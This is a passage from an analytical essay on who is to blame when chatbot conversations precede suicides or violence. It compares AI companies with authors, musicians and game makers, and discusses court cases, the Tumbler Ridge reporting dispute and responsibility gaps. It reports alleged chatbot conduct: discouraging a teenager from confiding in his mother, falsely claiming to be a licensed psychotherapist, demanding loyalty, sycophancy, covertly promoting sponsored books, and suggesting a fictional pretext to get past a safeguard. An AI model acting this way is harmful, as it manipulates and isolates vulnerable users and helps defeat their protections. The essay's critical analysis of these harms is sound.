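Some form of the foreseeability rule applies in 38 American states, but 26 of those also have rules that let a voluntary act or another sufficient cause break the chain of causation. Binder and Chiesa found no American case before Commonwealth v. Carter of a homicide conviction for purely verbal encouragement of an intentional suicide. They think the Massachusetts court relied on foreseeability. But the court also found that Carter overpowered Roy's will, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it cared only about foreseeable results. It seems to have accepted that a free choice breaks the chain and decided that Roy's choice wasn't free.

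They also point out that Carter stopped discouraging Roy at about the time she started encouraging him. If losing her support was enough to bring about his death, her encouragement made no difference, and the law rarely punishes someone merely for ceasing to help. The same problem arises with a chatbot that urges a user to get help in January but only listens in April. It may have stopped protecting him without having encouraged his suicide. If it tells him in April not to confide in his mother, it has done more than stop helping. A comforting song doesn't raise this problem, because it is the same in April as it was in January.

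### The Melchert-Dinkel case

William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal young woman. He told people he met that he would die when they did, encouraged them and gave them information about methods. Two of them, a man in England and a young woman in Canada, died by suicide. Minnesota law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide.

In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging suicide but kept the ban on assisting it. In a passage that Binder and Chiesa quote, the court held that speech in support of suicide is "an expression of a viewpoint on a matter of public concern". A trial judge later convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting the man's suicide.

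This resembles Scanlon's distinction, since the state may punish someone who supplies means but not someone who only supplies reasons. In Massachusetts, however, Carter went to jail for pressuring someone. The two courts applied different laws, but the contrast matters for chatbots. A conversation is far more dangerous than a manual if the test is pressure at a moment of doubt, but not necessarily if the test is supplying means.

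Melchert-Dinkel also lied. The people he wrote to believed that a sympathetic young woman would die when they did, so their choice wasn't informed, and by Hart and Honoré's standard he could still count as a cause of the harm. Garcia similarly alleges that a chatbot falsely told her son it was a licensed psychotherapist. If he believed it, he may have trusted its replies more than he would have trusted a fictional character's.

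Newman asks whether Carter's liability would have been different if she had given Roy a book with a chapter marked. Morally, the difference seems small, because someone who marks a chapter for a particular person in danger is responding to that person's situation, which a book cannot do. The book's author, by contrast, wrote for a general audience without singling out any reader. Newman concludes that current American law makes it difficult, if not impossible, to hold such authors accountable.

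### What makes a choice less free

Suppose a healthy, well-informed adult reads a novel and another talks to a chatbot, and each then does something harmful. If responsibility stops at the next voluntary act, neither the novel nor the chatbot is responsible, however well the chatbot's words fitted its user. If foreseeable results count, the fit matters a great deal. A novelist can foresee that one reader in 100,000 might come to harm, but a reply to someone who has just described a plan carries an obvious risk to a particular person. (Whether the company could foresee it is mainly a question about blame.)

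So on the stricter view, a chatbot can be more responsible than a book only when its user's choice is less free than a reader's. Many things can make a choice less free, but some of them were present before the conversation began.

**Youth** weakens the defence that the user made his own choice, but it does so whether he was reading a novel or talking to an AI, so it does little to separate a publisher's responsibility from an AI company's. Setzer was 14 and Raine was 16, and few people would hold a boy of 14 to a decision about his life as they would an adult. The Volokh Conspiracy makes this point by contrasting Roy with a 13-year-old girl who died after receiving messages from a fake MySpace account.

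Depression is harder to assess. Binder and Chiesa note that misery and the belief that nothing will relieve it can both be symptoms of the illness, and that people often underestimate how well they will recover from a disaster. They also cite the legal scholar Susan Stefan, who argues that mental illness doesn't automatically take away someone's capacity to choose rationally. A depressed woman may be able to decide where to live and still be badly wrong about whether she will ever feel better. The World Health Organization, which Newman quotes, says that most people who engage in suicidal behaviour are ambivalent about dying. It is therefore a mistake to treat someone's last act as a settled decision.

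If a book tells a depressed reader that treatment never works and he believes it, his choice is less informed, and the author has contributed to that. A chatbot can tell him the same thing and then explain away the fact that treatment helped him last year.

**Delusion** undermines the defence of free choice most clearly, because a man who attacks his mother in the belief that she is about to kill him doesn't know what he is doing. If Stein-Erik Soelberg got that belief from ChatGPT, as his estate alleges, his act wouldn't break the causal chain, just as the stranger's act wouldn't if someone had told them the petrol was water. If he already believed it, his illness makes him less to blame but doesn't make ChatGPT a cause. Every impairment on this list can show that a choice wasn't free, but someone still has to show that the chatbot affected the choice.

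The judge found Jaswant Singh Chail psychotic but still significantly responsible. On the strict view, his decision to go to Windsor Castle would probably break the causal chain from his chatbot's approval. That result is implausible if the approval settled his doubts, and it is a good reason to prefer Feinberg's view.

**Dependence** can grow out of the conversation itself. Carter could put pressure on Roy because she was his closest confidant and he had made her a promise. A companion chatbot can also extract a promise from a user and reproach him for breaking it, and one allegedly urged Setzer to stay "loyal" to it. People can be devoted to a singer or writer for years, but a song or book can't extract a promise from them or reproach them for breaking it. Experiments so far haven't settled whether heavy chatbot use makes people dependent.

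Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, so it is an exception to Scanlon's argument that the listener's judgement supersedes the speaker's contribution. When the bookselling chatbot promoted sponsored books, most of the people who chose one noticed no bias. Fixed works can manipulate too, as propaganda and dishonest advertising do. But their readers all have the same text, so they can discuss it and a critic can warn them about it. Nobody else sees a private conversation unless the user shares it.

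### The user who steers

Unlike a novel's reader, a chatbot user helps produce the words that influence him, as well as choosing how to act on them. Some of the despair in a chat log comes from the user, which seems to make a chatbot less responsible than a novel. OpenAI has made a version of this argument about Adam Raine, saying that he broke its terms of use and disguised his intentions.

But "steering" covers very different kinds of behaviour. Someone who writes every night about feeling hopeless steers the chatbot towards hopelessness, but he isn't trying to get a harmful reply and may not know that his mood affects the answers. He takes on no more responsibility for them than a patient whose mood influences a careless therapist.

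Someone who invents a story to get past a safeguard knows what he is doing, and this shifts some responsibility to him. A barman who serves a 16-year-old with a convincing false identity card is less to blame than one who never asks her age. But if a barman tells her, "I can serve you if you say you're 18", he can't use her lie as an excuse. It therefore matters whether ChatGPT suggested the fictional pretext to Adam, as his parents allege, or he thought of it himself.

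Bypassing a safeguard also doesn't show that someone's wish to die is settled. A person can plan carefully while hoping somebody will stop him. Roy researched and prepared for weeks, then got out of the truck. Moniz counted the preparation against the claim that Carter's messages had caused the death, but didn't let it excuse what she said after Roy changed his mind.

A user who tricks a chatbot isn't responsible for everything it says afterward. A boy who gets information by pretending to write a novel is partly responsible for obtaining it, but he didn't trick the chatbot into discouraging him from talking to his mother. A company that blames a user's misuse should have to show that the misuse produced the particular replies that did harm.

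The Raines' lawyer has replied that chatbots are built to be steered. That alone doesn't relieve the user of responsibility, because cars are also built to be steered, and a driver who aims one at a crowd is to blame for what happens. Unlike a car, though, a chatbot can change what its user wants while he is steering it, so his later instructions may partly result from its earlier replies.

How far a user can steer a chatbot also depends on its design. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, some chatbots behaved far worse than others with the same simulated people in crisis, so the users' steering can't explain most of the difference. A chatbot's makers can limit how far it goes along with a user's despair, while an author can't stop a reader from finding despair in a novel.

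When the user harms someone else, as Soelberg did, the defence that the user steered the chatbot is even weaker. If Phoenix Ikner asked ChatGPT the questions that Florida officials describe, his questions may make him more to blame for the shooting at Florida State University, but they don't reduce anyone else's duty to the people on campus.

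## Whether the author, the company or the AI system is to blame

Blame usually requires knowledge and control as well as causation, and authors, AI companies and chatbots differ greatly in both.

### What authors owe their readers

In *(When) Are Authors Culpable for Causing Harm?* (2023), the philosopher Marcus Arvan asks whether authors can be to blame when readers misuse their work. An author might be to blame for failing to guard against a harmful misreading, or for publishing ideas that other people were likely to put to harmful use, even if he took precautions. Arvan notes that a complete answer depends on disputed views about free speech.

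*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) adopts Arvan's general standard that everyone has a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm. The duty is pro tanto, so good enough reasons can outweigh it. An author can therefore be to blame without wanting anyone to suffer, but not for harm that no reasonably prudent person could have foreseen.

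The harm a prudent author can foresee changes over time. Goethe had little reason in 1774 to expect that a novel might lead readers to suicide. In the second edition, a year later, he added a verse in which the hero's ghost tells the reader not to follow him. The makers of *13 Reasons Why* could consult decades of research on this effect.

Publishing a book isn't wrong just because the publisher foresees some harm. A novel about suicide, for example, may comfort many more readers than it harms. The publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, had a much weaker excuse, because murder was the use the book described.

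### Novels, games and chatbots

Voinea and colleagues compare three kinds of fiction to work out what their creators answer for.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Complete before publication, almost none afterwards | Developers set the rules and can change them later | The company sets limits and can change them later, but doesn't choose each reply |
| Nature of the fiction | Fixed | Partly fixed | Changes with each user's messages |
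| Type of engagement | Readers interpret a finished story | Players act within the rules | Users help to write the story |
| Structure of the experience | Separate sessions with natural stopping points | Varies | Available at any hour, with no natural end |

Voinea and colleagues conclude that AI companies are responsible for foreseeable harm. They think it would be a mistake to hold a company less responsible because it controls single replies less than a novelist controls a sentence. Nobody at OpenAI chose the words that Adam Raine read, but companies can monitor conversations, so they can foresee the general kinds of harm that occur. They can also change a chatbot after its release, as Replika's makers did when its companions sexually harassed users. And they design chatbots in ways that make it hard to keep fiction and reality apart.

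The claim about control is mostly right. The tests by Liao and colleagues suggest that a company can have a great deal of control over how often harmful replies occur, even if it has little control over any one reply. Similarly, a brewery largely determines how many of its bottles are bad, though it doesn't taste every one.

Someone can also be indirectly to blame for an outcome because of something he did earlier. Montminy's *Derivative culpability* (2020) is about this kind of blame. A surgeon who drinks all night may be unable to keep his hands steady in the morning, but he is to blame for that. Similarly, a company that rewards sycophancy during training may be to blame for a reply the system gives months later, even if none of its staff saw it.

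But this contrast between authors and AI developers is overstated. Publishers can withdraw a book, even if they can't recall the copies already sold. Stephen King let his novel *Rage*, about a boy who takes his classmates hostage, go out of print after school shootings in the 1990s. Voinea and colleagues write that chatbots remain under their creators' control indefinitely. That is true of ChatGPT, which runs on computers that OpenAI controls, but the developer of a model that anyone can download can neither see the conversations nor change the copies. After release, that developer is in much the same position as a novelist, so most of its duty of care falls before release, when it can still test the model.

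### Whether chatbot users are pretending

Voinea and colleagues also hold that people who talk to chatbots are engaging with fictional characters. They build on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared fiction to children's games of make-believe. A novel guides what readers imagine, and a horror film can frighten someone who knows he is in no danger. A chatbot's text works similarly, except that it responds to the user, who helps decide what is true in the story. One of their examples is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who had ChatGPT play a boyfriend called Leo. She chose his personality, and ChatGPT added that he had two other lovers. She said she didn't believe Leo was real but that he had real effects on her life.

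This explains well how someone can know that a companion is a program and still love it. But the evidence comes largely from people who could describe their own pretending to a journalist or researcher, which someone who could no longer tell the fiction from reality would be unlikely to do. Jaswant Singh Chail hoped to be united with his Replika companion after death, and the judge found that he was psychotic, so he wasn't simply playing a game. Voinea and colleagues accept that children, teenagers and some other users may confuse the fiction with reality.

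Much chatbot use involves no story. A student who asks a chatbot for help with chemistry believes the answer. If he asks it a month later whether to confide in his mother, he will probably take the reply as real advice. Even in a role-play, a user may take some statements literally. Garcia alleges that a character claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and some users may believe such a claim while others treat it as part of the story.

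Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that conversation normally involves cooperation and trust, and that these habits lead people to treat a chatbot's output as the words of a competent speaker, even when they know it is automated. This explanation doesn't require users to be pretending. That matters for blame because people don't choose their conversational habits in the way that someone who starts a game of make-believe chooses at least some of its effects on him. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that the chat format is a design choice, since AI can take the form of specialized tools that don't converse.

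Voinea and colleagues partly allow for this. They call chatbots "leaky" fiction because the design weakens the barriers between the story and real life. The conversation looks like one in an ordinary messaging app, and the chatbot retains what the user told it last week. It may say it missed the user after a break in the conversation. Character.AI displays a notice that "everything Characters say is made up", but the rest of the screen can weaken its effect.

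They infer that companies do this on purpose, since keeping users attached makes money. That is plausible for a companion that expresses longing for its user and less so for memory, which has ordinary uses. But the argument doesn't depend on this inference, because a duty of care covers harms that a company should have foreseen as well as those it risked deliberately. It doesn't depend on role-play either, because a company that can see and correct harmful patterns has the same duty to a boy who asks for advice as to one who is playing a part.

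### Foreseeing harm to some users and to this one

A publisher that prints a million copies of a novel about suicide can be nearly certain that some of its readers will be in crisis, but it doesn't know which ones. Similarly, the owner of a ski resort knows when he opens for the season that somebody will probably get hurt. He should mark the dangerous slopes and train a rescue team, but he doesn't have to close the resort. If he sees a skier heading for a cliff, though, he has to shout a warning. He can no longer defend himself by pointing to the thousands of people enjoying their holiday, because warning one skier doesn't spoil it for them.

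AI companies know before they release a chatbot that some users will be suicidal. Once a user has described a plan, the system also has a sign that he in particular is in danger. A musician almost never gets such a sign. This difference is the clearest reason to think that a company can be more to blame than an author, and it holds even if the chatbot's words had no more effect than a song's.

OpenAI's software allegedly flagged messages in Adam Raine's case, but if nobody looked at them, no employee knew about him. The company would still have to explain why it built a system to flag messages and assigned nobody to review them.

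Making blame depend on having signs of danger seems to reward companies for not looking, since a company could avoid blame by never scanning a conversation. Most people would approve of an email provider that didn't read their mail, but an email provider only carries what its customers write to one another, whereas an AI company's product writes half the conversation. The chatbot must process a message to answer it, so it can respond to danger without any employee reading the conversation. A duty to make its replies safe therefore hardly conflicts with privacy, although a duty to tell someone else about the user does.

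### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The dispute over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, centres on that second duty. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it.

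Her messages referred to gun violence, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that The Logic summarizes. McHugh (2026), in *When The AI Says To Kill*, writes that about a dozen OpenAI employees suggested to their supervisors that the company report her to the police, but that its leaders decided against it.

Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that on 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. O'Leary writes that OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

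OpenAI's rule was to report a user if reviewers found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. O'Leary says the reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning in June. She adds that the company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. It would report the account under the new criteria.

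She dates the work on those criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect, having received no answer to similar questions the day before. If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI had a rule that covered the banned account while there was still a chance to prevent the attack, and it would have to explain why it did not recheck old cases. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

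It would be unfair to judge the leaders' decision not to call the police by what everyone knows now. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, says that reporting the account would have been better in hindsight, but that the company should be judged by its processes and whether it followed them. This is too lenient, because OpenAI also wrote the processes. Requiring imminent danger makes sense for calling an ambulance, but less so for calling the police, because someone may prepare an attack for months.

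The employees' concern is evidence that people could recognize the danger at the time. It would be stronger evidence if the public knew how often OpenAI's reviewers recommended reporting people who never hurt anyone.

Survivors allege in lawsuits that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has acknowledged that it found the account alarming enough to ban, which is less than knowing of a plan.

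### Blame for not acting

Failing to warn the police contributes to a death only if a warning would have prevented it. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. Officers might have found grounds to intervene, or they might have talked to her once and left, so nobody can say with confidence that a warning would have saved the eight victims.

That uncertainty matters more to whether the leaders are to blame for the deaths than to whether they are to blame for keeping quiet. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning man has done wrong even if it later turns out that nobody could have reached him in time. In the same way, the leaders' decision not to report could be wrong even if a report would have achieved nothing.

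People often judge a failure to help less harshly than an act that does harm. But OpenAI had a stronger duty than a stranger who happened to see Van Rootselaar's messages would have had, because it provided the service, looked for threats and acted on what it found. Banning a user who talks about shooting people is like throwing such a guest out of a hotel: it protects the business but doesn't make the person less dangerous. A ban can even make things worse if the company can no longer see what the person is doing.

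This accusation concerns what an AI company knows about its users, which an author usually doesn't know about readers, rather than how strongly a chatbot influences people. OpenAI would face the same accusation if Van Rootselaar had instead typed her thoughts into an online diary that it scanned for threats. *Mother Jones* has since published what it says were her conversations with ChatGPT, but it did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026). If the conversations are authentic and show encouragement, OpenAI would also have to answer for ChatGPT's replies.

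### False alarms and privacy

A company that reports more users to the police will catch more attackers, but also more people who are only angry, joking or writing fiction. Because attackers are rare, even accurate screening produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. Screening software flags 90 of the 100, along with about 100,000 other people, or one in 1,000. Human reviewers then report 80 of the 90 real cases to the police and dismiss 99% of the false ones. The police receive about 1,080 reports, of which 80, or about 7%, concern a real plan.

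That may be acceptable if it means 12 or 13 needless phone calls for each planned attack, but not if it means the same number of armed raids.

Geist fears that lower thresholds would expose innocent people to police investigations and encourage companies to monitor their users more closely. He adds that the same standards would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. A law could instead apply only to systems that take part in the conversation, but governments might well prefer the broader rule.

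He would start by making companies publish their standards and the number of users they report. OpenAI already publishes totals for child exploitation, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Similar totals for threats of violence would help outsiders judge whether a company's threshold for reporting users is sensible, especially if the police also disclosed how many reports led to anything.

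*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a law that would require companies to report clear threats and have independent experts decide the difficult cases. It concedes that mandatory reporting might not have resolved the Tumbler Ridge case, where a credible threat of imminent harm was not necessarily clear. The expert panel is the better part of the proposal, because a company that decides alone has its own reputation and costs to consider. But the panel would also mean that more strangers read private conversations.

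Fear of being reported can also do harm, because some people confide in a chatbot to avoid involving the police. If they expect to be reported, they may hide their plans or stop talking, and then the chatbot can't urge them to get help.

Gentler options exist for people who are a danger mainly to themselves. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company may notify parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, and it planned to let adults name a trusted contact who would receive an alert. An adult who names a contact has consented to that person being told, which removes most of the privacy objection, but the option doesn't help someone who has nobody to name.

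### Whether the chatbot itself can be to blame

An agent is a fitting target of blame only if it understands what it is doing and why that matters, and can act differently for that reason. Chatbots have something like some of these abilities. Liao and colleagues found that Grok often recognized a simulated crisis and still gave harmful replies, which would look reckless in a human adviser.

But an AI system may label a message as dangerous without understanding what death means to the person who wrote it. Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults and coercion, told McHugh that coercion in law requires intent, which he thinks AI cannot currently have. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a chatbot loses nothing when people criticize it, because it has no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for it. They were writing about LaMDA and Sparrow, two older systems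 from Google and DeepMind. Today's models are far more capable, but skill at mathematics or programming doesn't by itself give a system anything to lose. If future systems turn out to have interests, this objection to blaming them will no longer apply.

If chatbots can't be to blame, perhaps nobody is. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine learns from experience. He imagined a lift that adjusts itself to an office building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Matthias concluded that the manufacturer can't justly be held responsible for that behaviour, because it could neither predict nor control what the lift had learned. The manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

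Critics such as Daniel Tigard and Sebastian Köhler reply that these cases are often just accidents, or that somebody should have been more careful. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Many philosophers saw a responsibility gap, but the human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The responsibility gap argument is weaker for chatbots than for Matthias's lift, because the lift rewrites its own program in use, whereas a chatbot's underlying model normally doesn't change during a conversation. A company can't predict a particular reply, but before release it can test how the model responds to thousands of despairing messages.

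There may still be a gap in responsibility when a harm is new. Perhaps no prudent person would have expected the first delusions that grew out of long conversations with chatbots. By 2026, after many lawsuits and studies of chat logs, a company could no longer say that another such case was unforeseeable.

### Promises that nobody made

Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots create a different kind of responsibility gap. When a friend promises to mow your lawn, she owes it to you in particular, and you have a special standing to complain if she forgets. Someone who makes a statement similarly commits to its being true. Chatbots constantly produce what look like promises and statements, but it is unclear who owes the user anything.

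Several philosophers argue that a chatbot is a proxy through which the company or its engineers speak. Löhr agrees for simple cases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But if a more advanced Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, or promises to buy you something and doesn't, Löhr thinks it would be odd to say that Amazon made that statement or broke that promise, because the company neither chose the words nor could have predicted them. He concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, and he prefers the first option.

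His argument helps explain the conversations in the lawsuits. ChatGPT told Adam Raine that it had "seen it all" and was still his friend. A person who said that would be making a commitment they could betray. Nobody at OpenAI had made that commitment to him, and it is doubtful that the software could make one.

But a company can be responsible for words it didn't say. A newspaper editor doesn't assert what a reader's letter claims, yet he is to blame for printing one that will obviously get someone hurt. Similarly, a company that builds a system to offer friendship to lonely teenagers is responsible for that offer, even if the company itself never promised them anything.

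Löhr also excuses the company because the imagined Alexa is still learning about its owner. That may be an adequate excuse in one of his examples, cold food in an oven, but it would be a poor one for a harmful reply to a suicidal child, because a product that can do serious harm while it learns shouldn't learn by interacting with such a child.

Holding the chatbot responsible as well would do little for the families. It has no money to pay them, and any apology it gave would be generated text like the rest of its output. Doing so might also help a company escape responsibility, at least if people assume that more blame for one party means less for another.

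### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Experiments suggest that people tend to assume this. In 2021 Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart told 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning others by using a new fertilizer. Participants were willing to blame the system, particularly when they thought it knew about the risk. When the system was more sophisticated, they shifted some blame to it from its human user.

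In earlier experiments, Edmond Awad and colleagues gave people descriptions of crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

The two results support different conclusions, and neither concerns months of intimate conversation. A closer test would describe the same death and the same harmful sentence to all participants, but tell some that the sentence came from a novel and others that it came from ChatGPT. Participants would rate the user, the chatbot and its makers separately, because dividing 100 points among the three would force them to blame one party less whenever they blamed another more, even if they didn't think of blame that way.

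Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that a person can be fully blameworthy for what someone else freely does, though not necessarily the only one to blame. If two men plan a murder and one carries it out, each can deserve full blame, and recruiting a third man wouldn't reduce it.

Blomberg writes about people who intentionally create the conditions for another's act. That describes Michelle Carter better than it describes a careless company, but blame for carelessness isn't simply split between the parties either. If a doctor prescribes a dangerous dose and a pharmacist fails to check it, neither is less at fault because of the other's mistake.

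One person's conduct can reduce another's blame by changing what the other knew or could do, as when a user's convincing story leaves a company with no sign of danger. But the user's fault alone doesn't excuse the company. Likewise, if OpenAI's leaders were wrong not to report Van Rootselaar, that doesn't make her any less to blame for the killings.

Blame has no fixed total, but it is easily confused with causal contribution and compensation, which can have one. Beebee and Kaiserman measure causal contribution in shares that add up to one. In the case of compensation, a court that sets a sum for a family's loss may have to decide how much of it each defendant pays.

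## How courts have treated fixed and interactive works

A family suing over a death in an American court usually has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and thereby caused the death. If the harm came through words, the defendant can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A defendant who wins on any of these points usually wins the case, so courts have often ruled for musicians and publishers without deciding whether the work contributed to the death.

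### A live radio contest

In July 1970, KHJ, a Los Angeles radio station with nearly half the area's teenage audience, sent a disc jockey around the city in a red car. The station kept announcing where he was heading, and the first listener to reach him and meet some condition, such as answering a question, won cash. Two teenagers who had just missed a prize followed him in separate cars at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced an uninvolved driver off the road, and that driver died.

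In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld a jury's award of $300,000 to the victim's widow and children against the station and one of the teenagers. Justice Mosk wrote that the station could foresee a race because the disc jockey had noticed cars following him before. The teenagers' recklessness didn't excuse the station, since it was the danger that the contest created. Even Hart and Honoré could accept this, because the teenagers were careless and didn't mean to hurt anyone. Mosk rejected the free-speech defence in a few lines, writing that the First Amendment doesn't excuse injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

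The station warned that shops would now have to pay whenever a customer got hurt rushing to a sale. Mosk replied that an ordinary sale doesn't involve live broadcasts that keep urging people to get there first. The way KHJ addressed its listeners therefore counted against it, even though they all heard the same announcements. The station updated those announcements as the chase went on, but nobody there was responding to the two drivers.

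### Recorded music

John McCollum, a 19-year-old with serious emotional problems, died by suicide in 1984 while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His father and other plaintiffs sued Osbourne and CBS Records, relying on the radio case. They argued that Osbourne had a special relationship with his fans, partly because he addressed the listener as "you".

In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), a California appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit. Justice Croskey explained that Osbourne had made the recordings years earlier and that there was "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners."

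That sentence was part of the court's reasoning about whether Osbourne owed McCollum a duty of care. A chatbot's maker can't rely on that reasoning, because a chatbot does interact with a particular person. Other parts of the opinion also fit chatbots badly. Croskey thought that no rational person would take song lyrics as literal commands, but many people who ask for advice take the reply literally. He also saw no close connection between McCollum's death and a recording made years before, whereas a chatbot may have replied to someone minutes before he died.

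But KHJ was liable partly because of what it urged people to do, not only because it urged them live, so interaction alone wouldn't make a chatbot's maker liable.

Croskey also held that the First Amendment protected the music because it wasn't incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court had defined incitement as speech that is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Suicide is generally not a crime, but courts have applied the test to it. The McCollum plaintiffs would have had to show that Osbourne intended his listeners to die by suicide immediately and that they were likely to do so. "Suicide Solution", the song the plaintiffs objected to most, wasn't playing when John McCollum died.

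The legal scholar Clay Calvert, in *An AI Chatbot and a Teen's Death* (2024), expected the incitement test to be a serious obstacle for Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, because she would have to prove that the people behind Character.AI intended him to die. Calvert thought this highly unlikely. The defendants could also point out that thousands of minors had used the service and apparently only one had died. The argument about intent is strong, but the second argument depends on which users are counted, because a reply that is harmless to nearly everyone may be very likely to harm a user who has just said he is thinking about suicide.

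A court can also use the incitement test to overturn a jury's verdict. Calvert mentions a case against *Hustler* magazine over a boy who died after imitating something he had read about in one of its articles. A jury awarded damages, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1987 because the article, which warned readers not to try it, wasn't incitement.

Judas Priest won its trial even though the judge ruled against the band on free speech. Two young men in Nevada made a suicide pact in 1985, and their families blamed the words "do it", supposedly hidden in one of the band's songs. According to the University of Michigan's *Are subliminal messages legal?*, Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead ruled that the First Amendment doesn't protect subliminal messages, reasoning that people can't disagree with a message they don't know is there.

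After the trial, the judge found that the hidden words were on the recording, but only through a chance combination of sounds (Stars and Stripes, 1990). He also found that the research presented in court didn't show that such messages could lead to suicide. His ruling on causation covered only the hidden words, not the effect of heavy metal in general.

Chatbot users can read every word of a reply and argue with it, so Whitehead's ruling on speech doesn't apply directly. His reasoning might still apply to covert steering like that in the bookselling experiment, because people who don't notice the bias have no reason to argue with a recommendation.

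### A publisher who meant to help

In 1993 James Perry murdered three people for money, using the book *Hit Man* as his guide. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Enterprises. Paladin conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended the book to help murderers, but argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway.

A federal appeals court disagreed in 1997 in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (reprinted in part in Gillman, Graber and Whittington 2013). Judge Michael Luttig's opinion distinguished arguing that crime is justified, which the First Amendment usually protects, from helping someone commit it. He justified treating a fixed work harshly partly by comparing it to teaching in person, describing the instructions as so detailed that it was "as if the instructor were literally present" with the murderer.

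Luttig relied even more on intent. Publishers and film-makers whose work inspires a crime almost never mean to help the criminal, so he thought his ruling wouldn't expose them to lawsuits over copycat crimes. He also held that writing for a wide audience was no defence for someone who intended to help.

A lawsuit over the film *Natural Born Killers* supports his prediction. A Louisiana appeals court let it proceed in 1998 because someone might foreseeably imitate the film, according to Freedom Forum's *When Publishers Are Responsible for Harm*. A trial court later dismissed it for lack of proof that the filmmakers intended to incite violence.

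On this reasoning, a chatbot is more like an instructor than any manual is, because it can answer follow-up questions. But that ability doesn't establish the intent. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse such questions, and sometimes fails, is in a very different position from a publisher that intended to train killers.

### Games that respond within rules

Courts have generally treated games much like books. A player's choices change what happens in a game, but only within rules set in advance.

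In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a mother alleged that the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* had caused her son, a devoted player, to lose control of his will and kill himself. A federal appeals court ruled for TSR, the game's maker, without deciding the free-speech question. It held that TSR couldn't reasonably have foreseen the death and wasn't at fault for selling the game without checking every player's state of mind. It also relied on the old rule that suicide is usually an intervening act.

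This was fair to TSR, which sold rule books and never met the players. In *Dungeons & Dragons*, one player, the dungeon master, makes up the story and responds to what the others do. TSR supplied only the rules, whereas an AI company also supplies the system that makes up the story and responds to the user.

In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother sued the makers of *Mortal Kombat* after her 13-year-old son's friend killed him. She alleged that the friend was obsessed with the game and believed he was one of its characters, and that an interactive game affects people differently from a film. A federal judge in Connecticut dismissed the case, holding that the game wasn't a "product" under state law because her complaint was about its ideas and images. The judge also held that the game didn't lose First Amendment protection by being interactive.

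The Supreme Court considered interactivity in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. California argued that these games are especially dangerous because players take part in the violence. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that children had been choosing what happened next in adventure books since at least 1969. He cited Judge Richard Posner's remark that "all literature is interactive", because a good story makes readers identify with its characters and quarrel with them. Scalia saw the difference between games and books as one of degree.

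Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. He warned his colleagues not to assume that a new technology is just like an old one, and thought that playing a violent game might be very different from reading about violence.

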